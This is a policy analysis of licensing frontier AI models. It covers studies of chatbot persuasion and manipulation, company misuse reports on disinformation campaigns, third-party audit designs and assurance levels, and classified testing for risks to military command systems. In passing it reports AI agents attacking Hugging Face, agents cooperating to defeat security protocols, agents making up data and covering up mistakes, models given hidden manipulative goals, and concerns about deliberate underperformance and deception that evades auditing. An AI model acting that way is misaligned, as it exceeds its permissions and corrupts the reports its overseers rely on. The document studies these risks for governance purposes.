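David Rand, one of the *Nature* researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", though larger than he would expect from campaign adverts. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot shifted likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, about four times the average for past political adverts. The effect reached double digits when about 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, probably because people had firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics.

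The 2026 contest with human experts was a demanding test because the 56 debaters included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary online workers by 8.2. In a separate trial, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control group, those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

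The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it only tied with debaters who had since had eight hours of coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims barely correlated with participants' sense that the other side had lied.

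The *Science* study is the most useful for licensing because it separates the causes of persuasiveness. Ten times more training compute added about 1.6 points to persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, a gap that would take about 160 times more compute to produce on the study's fitted curve. More persuasive set-ups also tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive ones, about 30 percent of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. But telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims.

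DeepMind's experiment tested manipulation, which Akbulut and colleagues define as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting fear or misrepresenting facts. They gave two versions of the model a hidden goal and told one of them to use manipulative tactics as well. On public policy, that version used such tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies and the other in 8.8 percent, yet the two were about equally effective. An agency that only counted manipulative tactics would therefore learn little about how many people a model could mislead.

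The cheapest tests use no human subjects. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of 13 models, uses GPT-4o as both the simulated user and the judge. A benchmark like this can show whether a new version of a model has become more manipulative, but not whether the manipulation would work on people. In DeepMind's trials, simulated conversations also contained more manipulative tactics than conversations with real people.

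### From volunteers to officials

None of these experiments tested an official in a crisis. The participants were mostly paid online volunteers who chatted with a stranger about politics, money or health. In the 2026 contest the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and a leader might have less time than that to judge a missile warning. The participants also had no staff or classified reports, and no one to telephone.

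The participants were also mostly giving opinions. Making someone a little more favourable to a tax is different from convincing them that a missile is in the air, a claim that radar can check. Behaviour is even harder to predict from opinions than factual beliefs are. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier evidence that AI's effects on opinions and behaviour can be uncorrelated. In DeepMind's policy experiment, people who talked to the model were more willing to sign a petition than those who read cards, but not significantly more willing to donate.

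AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Specialists in a foreign ministry know far more than either group, so they may be harder to persuade, but the experiments don't show how much harder.

Results also vary by country. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries. A test on British volunteers would therefore be a poor guide to a crisis between India and Pakistan.

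When researchers followed up with participants in the 2026 attitude experiments after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring about elections but less so about crises, which can end in days, before much of the effect has faded.

An AI impersonating an official would have to write at human speed, because a foreign minister who sent 300 polished words within a second of every question would arouse suspicion. It would lose the advantage that AI had over the debaters, but it would still be as persuasive as a coached expert and could talk to hundreds of officials at once. It would also benefit from the trust between each official and the person it imitates. That trust made the 2008 hoax call to Pakistan's president dangerous, and a licensing test that reused the method of experiments with strangers would not measure it.

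The results apply best to public pressure on a government. Most people know little about a border incident in another region, so their views on it may be as easy to change as their views on psychedelics. But somebody would first have to get a large part of the public into long conversations with a chatbot. Nature Asia (2025) also notes that participants in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effect would be the same in real politics.

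### How developers and the EU classify the risk

Companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. OpenAI removed it from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, choosing to handle it through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

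In 2026, Anthropic began testing models' ability to run influence campaigns, starting with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary, the model uses simulated social media tools and has to get past moderators and opponents. One scenario is a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting. The testers used a version of the model with reduced safety training to measure its ability rather than the strength of its safeguards.

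Testing models for disinformation risk is still unusual. Stelling and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks tend to focus on set categories of risk, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

Even those who agree that manipulation is serious define it differently. Akbulut and colleagues treat an attempt to manipulate as harmful whether or not it works. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The code of practice also defines manipulation mainly by its outcome. A model that constantly appealed to guilt but convinced nobody would do badly under the first approach and might pass under the second.

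Neither approach addresses military decisions. DeepMind's researchers looked for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false promises. A calmly worded false report of a troop movement might contain none of them. An agency that licensed models to guard against the risks Chaudhry and Klein describe would have to write a new definition based on false beliefs about military events.

### Whether frontier models add to the danger

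Licensing frontier models does little to prevent disinformation if a campaign can succeed without them. Sceptics have a strong case, because convincing content is already easy to produce and the difficult part is getting people to see it.

The *Science* study supports the claim about cheap content. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat that of a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The researchers estimate that training Llama took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the threshold in the American state laws. However, the result is weaker evidence about small models because the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations.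 An attacker would have to build a substitute or gain access to a similar model.

Company reports on misuse support the claim about distribution. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Istanbul company that used Claude to build a platform with about a thousand fake X accounts, aimed at voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread to real communities. The platform's dashboard recorded millions of views, but Anthropic could not verify them, and one setting let users order artificial views. In Bangladesh, one man used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, again with no evidence of a wide audience.

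The operations most certain to reach an audience already owned their channels. Staff and contractors working for Russian state media used Claude to edit their copy, and at least one item was broadcast. Another item was a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), people who misuse the company's models typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and seldom keep to one platform. A model is therefore only one part of what they need.

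These reports cover only the campaigns that the companies noticed and chose to disclose, so they would miss one that deceived a ministry without attracting attention. None of the influence operations in Anthropic's report used the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This suggests that operators could manage without them, but it may also reflect tighter access to those models.

Defenders of licensing can reply that a stronger model would change how disinformation is spread as well as what it says. A campaign needs someone to invent characters, keep their stories consistent, answer replies and open new accounts when a platform closes the old ones. Less capable models already do parts of this work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. A model that could do the whole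 job for weeks might give one person the reach of a large organisation. Conversation also makes automation more valuable, because in the *Science* study talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a message written by the same model.

The evidence for personalisation is weaker. In the *Science* study, giving the AI information about the participant, such as age, party and initial opinion, added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. An attacker with stolen emails would know much more about an official, such as which colleague he trusts and how that colleague writes, so the small effect may not apply to targeted deception.

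A disinformation campaign also doesn't always need a large audience. During the 2026 war with Iran, an Iranian operation attributed false claims to the American research institutes RAND, Brookings and CSIS. Government analysts read these institutes' reports, so a false one could matter even if it reached only a few of them. But older models can easily write a plausible think-tank summary.

Present evidence suggests that frontier models add little to people's ability to produce fakes, but it is unclear how much they help with running disinformation campaigns. A licensing test should therefore focus on how much a model helps people run these campaigns or deceive particular individuals.

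### A pass-or-fail test, and where it breaks

An agency could test a model by running a crisis exercise with small teams of retired officers and diplomats. Each team would get a fictional crisis, with sensor reports, news, private messages and a telephone line for checking claims. Attackers would try to convince the team that an enemy was about to strike. Half the teams would face attackers using the new model with its safeguards removed, and the rest would face equally skilled attackers using the best model that anyone can download.

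The examiners would measure the share of teams that recommended an alert or an attack because of false information. The new model would fail if that share was at least 10 percentage points higher than with the downloadable model and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

This test would measure the danger more directly than a survey of voters, but it would be very hard to run. If the downloadable model deceives 10 percent of teams, the examiners would need about 200 teams in each of the two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 20 percent. With four people per team, they would need 1,600 retired officials to test one model. The agency could use students instead, but would then be measuring how easily students are deceived. Neither the students nor the officials would face the consequences of ordering an attack, a weakness this test shares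 with the NATO exercise.

Whether a model passes also depends on the checking procedure that the examiners write. If every team has to call back to verify a message before acting on it, neither model will deceive more than a few teams, and every model will pass. If the teams have no way to check, simple fakes may deceive so many of them that a better model can add little. A new model would stand out only if teams can check but don't always have to, and governments differ in how much checking their own procedures involve.

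The exercise also assumes that the attackers can reach their targets, so it sets r to 1 in the formula above and measures s and a. The agency could add a simulated platform like Anthropic's to test whether the model can get its content through, but the agency would learn little from this about whether the content could reach an official's private phone.

Examiners can judge truth more easily inside the exercise than outside it, because they invented the facts. An agency that applied the same standard to real political content would have to decide what was true, which would raise serious free-speech problems.

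The last difficulty is that the standard of comparison moves. Suppose a developer wants to release a downloadable model that deceives a share of teams 9 percentage points higher than the current best one does. The model passes and becomes the new standard, so the next model can add another 9 points. After three such releases, the share of teams deceived has risen by 27 points, and no model has failed the test. Stelling and colleagues see the same weakness in company frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors. A fixed limit, such as no more than 20 percent of teams deceived, would prevent this. But once a downloadable model had exceeded the limit, the agency would have to refuse every equally capable product, even though attackers could already do the same harm with the downloadable one.

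## Who audits, with what access and how much assurance

A developer that tests its own model decides which tests to run, how long to run them and what to publish. An audit gives those decisions to someone outside the company. People use "audit" for two different jobs. In a capability audit, the examiner tests what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network. In a compliance audit, the examiner checks whether the company obeys the law and its own safety rules, such as a rule that managers must see the test results before approving a release.

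An audit of whether a company follows its own safety rules can reach the opposite conclusion from an audit of whether its model is dangerous. If the rules cover only biological weapons, a compliance auditor could truthfully report that the company followed all of them, even if its model could take over the network of a satellite operator that serves the army. Another company might ignore its rules while its model is too weak to do much damage.

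Chaudhry and Klein's proposal mainly needs a capability audit, because the regime they describe would evaluate what a system could do in a crisis or to a command system. It also needs some compliance checks to confirm that the company releases the same model the examiners tested, keeps its safeguards switched on and has no stronger model running internally.

### One audit from start to finish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed public plan for such audits. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models and could gain from more auditing, although the paper is fairly frank about what audits miss.

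An audit starts with a contract that defines its scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A developer may have preview versions, internal research models and custom versions for large customers, and the public model may be the best behaved. An audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the internal model that took part in the Hugging Face attack. For a licence concerned with command systems, the contract would also need to name attacks on military networks and the deception of officials, because a general heading such as "misuse" would let an auditor test something easier.

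If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient even when the fee does not depend on the result, because the company decides whom to hire next year. Auditors in other industries treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides about 10 or 15 percent of their fees. That limit would be hard to keep here. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so an auditor that worked only for those five, and equally for each, would get 20 percent of its income from every client. Brundage and colleagues therefore want payment models that do not depend on the audited company, and hoped for progress by the end of 2026. One such model would be a levy on all developers, paid into a fund that a regulator controls.

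Small auditing firms also risk being sued by a developer whose share price falls after a bad report, and a firm that cannot afford the lawsuit might refuse to audit the most dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice.

Before testing, the auditor should write down the questions, the measures and the standard for success, so that nobody can change the standard afterwards. The auditor tests the model with its safeguards on and off. The company should not watch the tests or train the model on the questions. To check that customers get the same model, the auditor can compare statistical patterns in the output of the tested and released versions.

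The company sees the draft findings and can correct factual errors or supply missing evidence. Its objections go into the record, and an arbitrator can settle disputes. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

The audit report recommends repairs, which the company may be able to make before publication. This is good for safety, but a reader who sees only the final version may think the auditor found fewer problems than it did. Listing the repaired faults in the published report would solve this. The auditor would also have to test each repair, since a filter that blocks one way of asking for an exploit may let another through.

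Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, the company's board and executives get the full audit report, and sometimes regulators do too. The public gets a summary, which the auditor confirms is fair.

How often an audit should be repeated depends on what it covers. Management practices change slowly, so a review once or twice a year may be enough. A training run, a release or a serious incident should trigger a new review, and software should monitor filters and settings continuously. A certificate would lapse when something important changed, but there is no agreement on how much more capable a model must become before it needs a new audit.

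### What deeper access adds

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the early case for deeper access in a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Most audits of leading models at the time relied on black-box access, where the auditor can only give the model questions or tasks and read its output. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights (its trained parameters) and internal calculations, and so can attack the model more effectively, study how it reaches an answer and train it further. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which would help them decide where to look.

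Black-box access is sometimes enough for a cyber test. If the auditor can switch off the safety filters and the model then breaks into a test network, white-box access adds little to the finding. White-box access is much more useful when the model fails, because the auditor can use further training to look for a hidden ability, or search the training data to see whether the model had memorised the puzzles it did solve.

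Auditors can learn things from a company's records and staff that no test of the finished model could reveal. The METR and Redwood investigators, for example, needed the recorded reasoning to learn why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. Records of computing use can reveal a model that the company never mentioned. Interviews can show that managers routinely approve releases before the test results arrive, whatever the written rules require.

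The main drawback of giving auditors a model's weights is the security risk. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and every auditor with a copy is another possible source of a leak. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. To reduce the risk, auditors could work on monitored computers at the company's premises, as buyers do when they inspect a firm before a merger. They could also use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that lets each side keep its data hidden from the other. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only with small systems that the public did not use. Export controls may also stop foreign auditors from seeing some material.

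### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can do very different amounts of work and both report no serious problems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. The levels measure confidence in the audit rather than the safety of the company, so an auditor could conclude at a high AAL that a company's safeguards are very poor.

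| Level | Time | Main evidence | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some documents; the company's written statements | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
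| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model; continuous monitoring; all relevant staff and internal messages | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

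Brundage and colleagues describe the cost figures as loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, though heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

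At AAL-1, an auditor largely accepts the company's description of its own practices. At AAL-2, the auditor checks it by repeating some of the company's tests, reading the records of how managers approved a release and looking for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. AAL-3 auditors can examine any system or decision, and someone other than the company has to pay them. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to arms-control verification, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

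A licensing agency could choose the assurance level to suit each decision. An AAL-1 audit costs about half a million dollars and would be enough to show that a model can take over a hardened server. If a model passed but was close to the limit, the agency could require AAL-2, because the three weeks of queries in an AAL-1 audit can easily miss an ability. AAL-2 would take longer and cost more, but $1 million is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

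### What Illinois and California require

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. Its audit clause is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the whole text of the bill in May. National Law Review's summary of the signed Act gives the same dates, publication rule and fines as the amendment.

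From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to start. The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the clause does not limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client.

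The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The clause does not mention access to the model itself. The auditor's signed report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any important departures from the rules, the developer's internal controls and the auditor's conflicts of interest.

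Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask to see the report, the developer can still make the redactions it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions where it can do so without revealing what they protect. Khan criticised a similar audit in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law because the auditor would check whether the company followed the company's own framework, but not whether its reports were complete or its redactions justified. She suggests filing a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator and naming someone to settle disputes.

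The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An AAL-2 audit would cost at least $1 million, so a company that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved. For a large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so bad publicity would probably be a greater worry than the fine.

Illinois requires a compliance audit. The company's framework must describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, so the auditor can confirm that someone tested the model as promised, but the audit clause does not require the auditor to repeat the test. The law's definition of catastrophic risk does not include deceiving a government, so a framework could omit disinformation and still pass. The clause is more useful for risks inside the company, because the framework must also cover the internal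 use of models. A good auditor might therefore notice, before an accident, that hacking experiments are poorly contained.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which Mondaq describes as the first US regulatory framework for AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out a covered AI audit in California to register first. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. This definition is close to that of the compliance audit in Illinois, and it might not cover a laboratory that only measured hacking ability. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, in the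 previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for ten years. The state can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of auditing. An auditor that proves its expertise in AI risk can become an "independent verification organisation", and must then report every year on its methods and funding. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts may count the audit in the developer's favour, but Mondaq considers the phrase unclear.

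Nine days later, Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its preamble cites AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat security protocols. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027. Mondaq reports that both dates apply to the register.

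The order also asked for recommendations on stronger rules, which could lead to a special session of the legislature, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, are that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If the legislature agreed, auditors could judge a company by a public standard instead of the company's own rules, and California would come much closer to the capability audits that Chaudhry and Klein's proposal needs.

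California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, while the state verifies their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, defends this approach because AI changes too quickly for legislators to know which practices to require. It acknowledges that verification is still underdeveloped and that California will need stronger testing and assessment, among other things. It also treats the level of detail in company frameworks as a key early choice. Detail matters to auditors because a promise to "test for cyber risk" is almost impossible to break, while a promise to run 50 attempts on a named test network before release is easy to check.

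The Carnegie report also shows how small the pool of experts is. By the time it came out in November 2026, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who advised on it, had joined OpenAI. A long ban on moving between companies and auditors would exclude many qualified people. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs within an audit but not lead it.

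### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside the company on an ongoing basis. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

An embedded evaluator can see things that an annual auditor would read about months later, if at all. Someone on site might have questioned the design of the experiment that led to the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator could also check whether the company's public account of its problems is complete. In the week of Newsom's order, OpenAI published six reports of worrying behaviour by its AI agents, such as making up data and covering up mistakes, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Outsiders had no way to know whether OpenAI had left out other incidents that it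 should have reported.

Evaluators who share an office with a development team for a year may come to like its members and accept their assumptions. The company also controls which meetings they attend and which files they see, and it may control what they publish, as OpenAI partly did with the METR and Redwood report. An evaluator who stays for years needs firmer terms, including payment from another source, regular rotation and a right to tell a regulator about a danger without asking the company first.

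A voluntary promise can't guarantee those terms, because the company can change them or end the arrangement. California took up the idea within a week, when Newsom's order asked experts to consider whether the law should require frontier companies to have a verification organisation on site for regular audits. The November recommendations propose independent testing at every stage, but they are not yet law.

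### Military secrets

An examiner judging whether a model could harm a command system needs to know what software the system runs, how its parts connect and which faults its owner has not fixed. Private auditors do not have this information. Government agencies have it but cannot publish it, and some might want to use the model themselves.

The assurance levels don't solve this problem. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors may need security clearances at AAL-4, the highest level. But even a two-week test of one model would need cleared examiners if it used a copy of a military network. An AAL-3 auditor without a clearance could learn almost everything about the company without finding out whether its model can reach a missile-warning system.

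A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps design the classified tests under Executive Order 14409 and judges the results, so no outside expert can catch an error. A harmless model might be delayed needlessly, or a dangerous one released without safeguards. The secrecy also gives companies less reason to join a voluntary scheme.

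The NSA also has a conflict of interest that the memo doesn't discuss. The agency protects American networks, but it also breaks into foreign ones to gather intelligence. A model that finds unknown flaws is most useful for spying while nobody else has it and the flaws are unpatched, so the NSA could gain from a long delay before release or from keeping quiet about what the model found. In 2017 Microsoft said that the WannaCry attackers had used exploits stolen from the NSA, which suggests that the agency had kept a serious Windows flaw secret for its own use. This doesn't mean the NSA would distort a test of an AI model, but the secrecy of the tests would make it hard for outsiders to find out if it did.

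**Cleared outside auditors** could test the models and leave the decision to the NSA director. The Federation's memo proposes four research centres that already do classified work, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Universities or non-profits typically run such centres with federal money. The centres would test each model in a secure environment and report that it exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The memo's rough estimate is $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, with about 15 to 30 tests a year at the start. At that volume, each test in later years would cost between $0.7 million and $3.3 million, similar to an AAL-2 audit.

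These centres would be independent of AI companies, because their contracts restrict outside work. They would be less independent of the NSA, because it is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors all four. The memo acknowledges that they are not perfectly insulated. A commercial auditor with cleared staff would instead be less independent of the companies it audits, since they would probably provide most of its income.

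**A government institute** would remove the need for an industry of private auditors. Khan thinks that with so few frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. A civilian institute would also have no espionage operations that could use the exploits it found. The UK's AISI has tested leading models and published useful results, though not on military networks. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a small budget, and the Federation doubts in its memo that CAISI could test enough models within the 30 days that the order allows. Khan adds that the government still lacks workable arrangements for clearances and data-sharing, so even a well-funded institute might not get the secret information it needed.

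**A split audit** would assign the public and secret tests to different examiners. An accredited private auditor or a civilian institute would run the public tests, examine the company's controls and publish the results. A cleared team would run the secret tests on the few models that needed them. That team would read the full public audit, confirm that it was testing the same version of the model, and release only one of the memo's three results.

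This is the best of the three for the proposal. Outsiders could examine and criticize most of the evidence, and very few people would have to see the military network. The public tests would also cover the satellites, suppliers and office software an attacker is most likely to try first. For disinformation, the public part could measure how well a model deceives volunteers, and the cleared team could repeat the exercise with the procedures officials use to check a message.

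Companies would still have to take the classified tests on trust, since a company could pass every public test and then face a restriction because of a result it can't read. A second cleared team could repeat a sample of the tests, preferably a team that answers to a different department, such as one from an Energy Department laboratory. The rules should also require examiners to report any flaw they find in commercial software to its maker by a fixed deadline. That would limit the NSA's opportunity to keep such flaws for itself, and the testing would also help improve defences.

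Time may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. The executive order asks developers for up to 30 days of access before the first release to trusted partners, but an AAL-2 audit takes months. A split audit at that level could fit into 30 days only if the public part began during the model's training. The cleared team would then have to repeat the most important tests on the finished version.

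## What a licence would permit, and on what conditions

An agency with an auditor's findings still has to decide what the developer may do with the model. It could require permission to train the model, to use it inside the company, to give it to selected customers, to release it to everyone, or to publish its weights so that anyone can run a copy. If the agency requires permission at an earlier stage, it can prevent more harm but knows less about the model.

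### Where to require permission

Before training, there is no model to test, so the agency would have to judge a plan, including the amount of computation, the security of the data centre and the developer's forecast of what the model will be able to do. Refusing a licence at this stage would prevent every later harm from the model, including its theft. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the threat of theft as one reason why licensing deployment alone may not be enough. Delay costs the developer little while the project is being planned, but much more once the developer is paying for idle chips.

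Internal use can begin as soon as a version of the model works. By then the agency can test the model, and it can still prevent accidents like the attack on Hugging Face. But internal use is hard to detect, because a company could finish a supervised training run, copy the model and let its engineers use it secretly. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for AI licensing, rates secret use among the hardest problems to solve and recommends protecting whistleblowers. Delaying internal use slows the company's own research and could also slow safety work, so the rules would have to let the company run the model for testing.

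With limited access, the agency can add reports from customers to the test results. It can still prevent misuse by the general public, and the company knows every user and can cut off any of them. Delay mainly hurts customers who would have used the model to repair their own software.

The agency knows more by the time a model is generally released, but a single misuse may be enough to cause the harm. If the model runs on the company's computers, the company can watch for attacks and switch the model off, though it can't take back an exploit that someone has already copied. If release is delayed, the developer loses sales and perhaps its lead over rivals.

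Publishing the weights is the last step an agency could control, because nobody can recall the copies. Examiners would have to train the model further to remove its safeguards, as an attacker would, and then test it. Delaying publication hurts researchers and small companies that want to run the model on their own machines.

I think the step from limited access to general release matters most for attacks on command systems, because satellite operators and software companies can use the limited-access period to fix the security flaws the model finds. Internal use also needs rules, mainly about how developers contain hacking experiments. A licence to train is harder to justify by this danger alone, since the agency would have to refuse a model based on a forecast of its abilities.

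### From Altman's testimony to detailed designs

In his 2023 testimony, Altman asked Congress for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* objected that licensing would be especially inadequate if it covered only models above that scale.

Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, developed the idea later that year. Their examples of dangerous abilities include personalised disinformation and cyber-offence. They suggested requiring a licence to deploy a model widely, and possibly to develop one, but only for the most dangerous activities and only where other rules seemed inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive.

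In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework. The Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice supported a similar federal system in the institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*.

The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) supplies many of the details missing from Chaudhry and Klein's brief. A model would need a licence for distribution if it passed any one of several thresholds, such as 10^25 FLOP of training compute, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens of training data or a set score on a benchmark. Auditors employed or accredited by the government could block its release. Using several thresholds makes evasion harder, but the token threshold could cover many weak models. The 8-billion-parameter distilled model described earlier was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which puts it right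 at that threshold, although its training took about a thousandth of the compute threshold in the state laws.

Three other designs differ in how many permissions they require. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Smith (2024) compares several ways of arranging licences without choosing one. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a new federal agency.

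| Design | What needs permission | Threshold | Power to intervene later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Training, then deployment in a stated setting | 10^26 FLOP | Pause training; suspend or revoke approval; fine the developer |
| ControlAI | Training; large data centres; applications built on a licensed model | 10^25 FLOP for training; 10^17 FLOP per second for data centres | Order a shutdown |
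| Smith | Hardware, training and deployment, under one licence or several | None given | Attach conditions that continue after deployment |

*Certified Safe* bases much of its procedure on that of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Before training, the developer predicts how well the model will perform at several checkpoints (versions saved during training). If the model is already among the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving fast, the licensing agency can halt the run. Developers have a reason to predict accurately, because forecasting too high commits them to expensive safeguards and forecasting too low risks a pause.

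To save time, the agency and the developer use the months of training to agree on a list of safety requirements and a test for each. The developer runs the tests on the finished model, and the agency repeats a sample of them, preferably without saying in advance which ones. If the model passes, the agency issues a document that states where and how the developer may deploy it.

ControlAI's scheme is much broader. A data centre at its threshold would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the rule would cover many sites that could not train a frontier model alone. Covering these sites would make it harder to split a training run between them, but the agency would have many more licensees to supervise. The application licence would also require companies that build on a licensed model to declare their purpose and sector. That would burden many ordinary businesses and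 do little to protect command systems, because an attacker would not declare his real purpose.

ControlAI also wants to ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, a much broader aim than protecting military command. It advises against putting the regulator in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, because legal restrictions on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with US companies. The current US arrangement, under Executive Order 14409, gives the central decision to the director of the NSA, one of those agencies.

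In Smith's example of separate licences, Microsoft would need one for its data centres, while OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to deploy it. A simpler scheme would require a licence only for deployment, with rules on how the developer must have trained the model. The agency would make fewer decisions, but it might learn about poor security only after someone had stolen the model.

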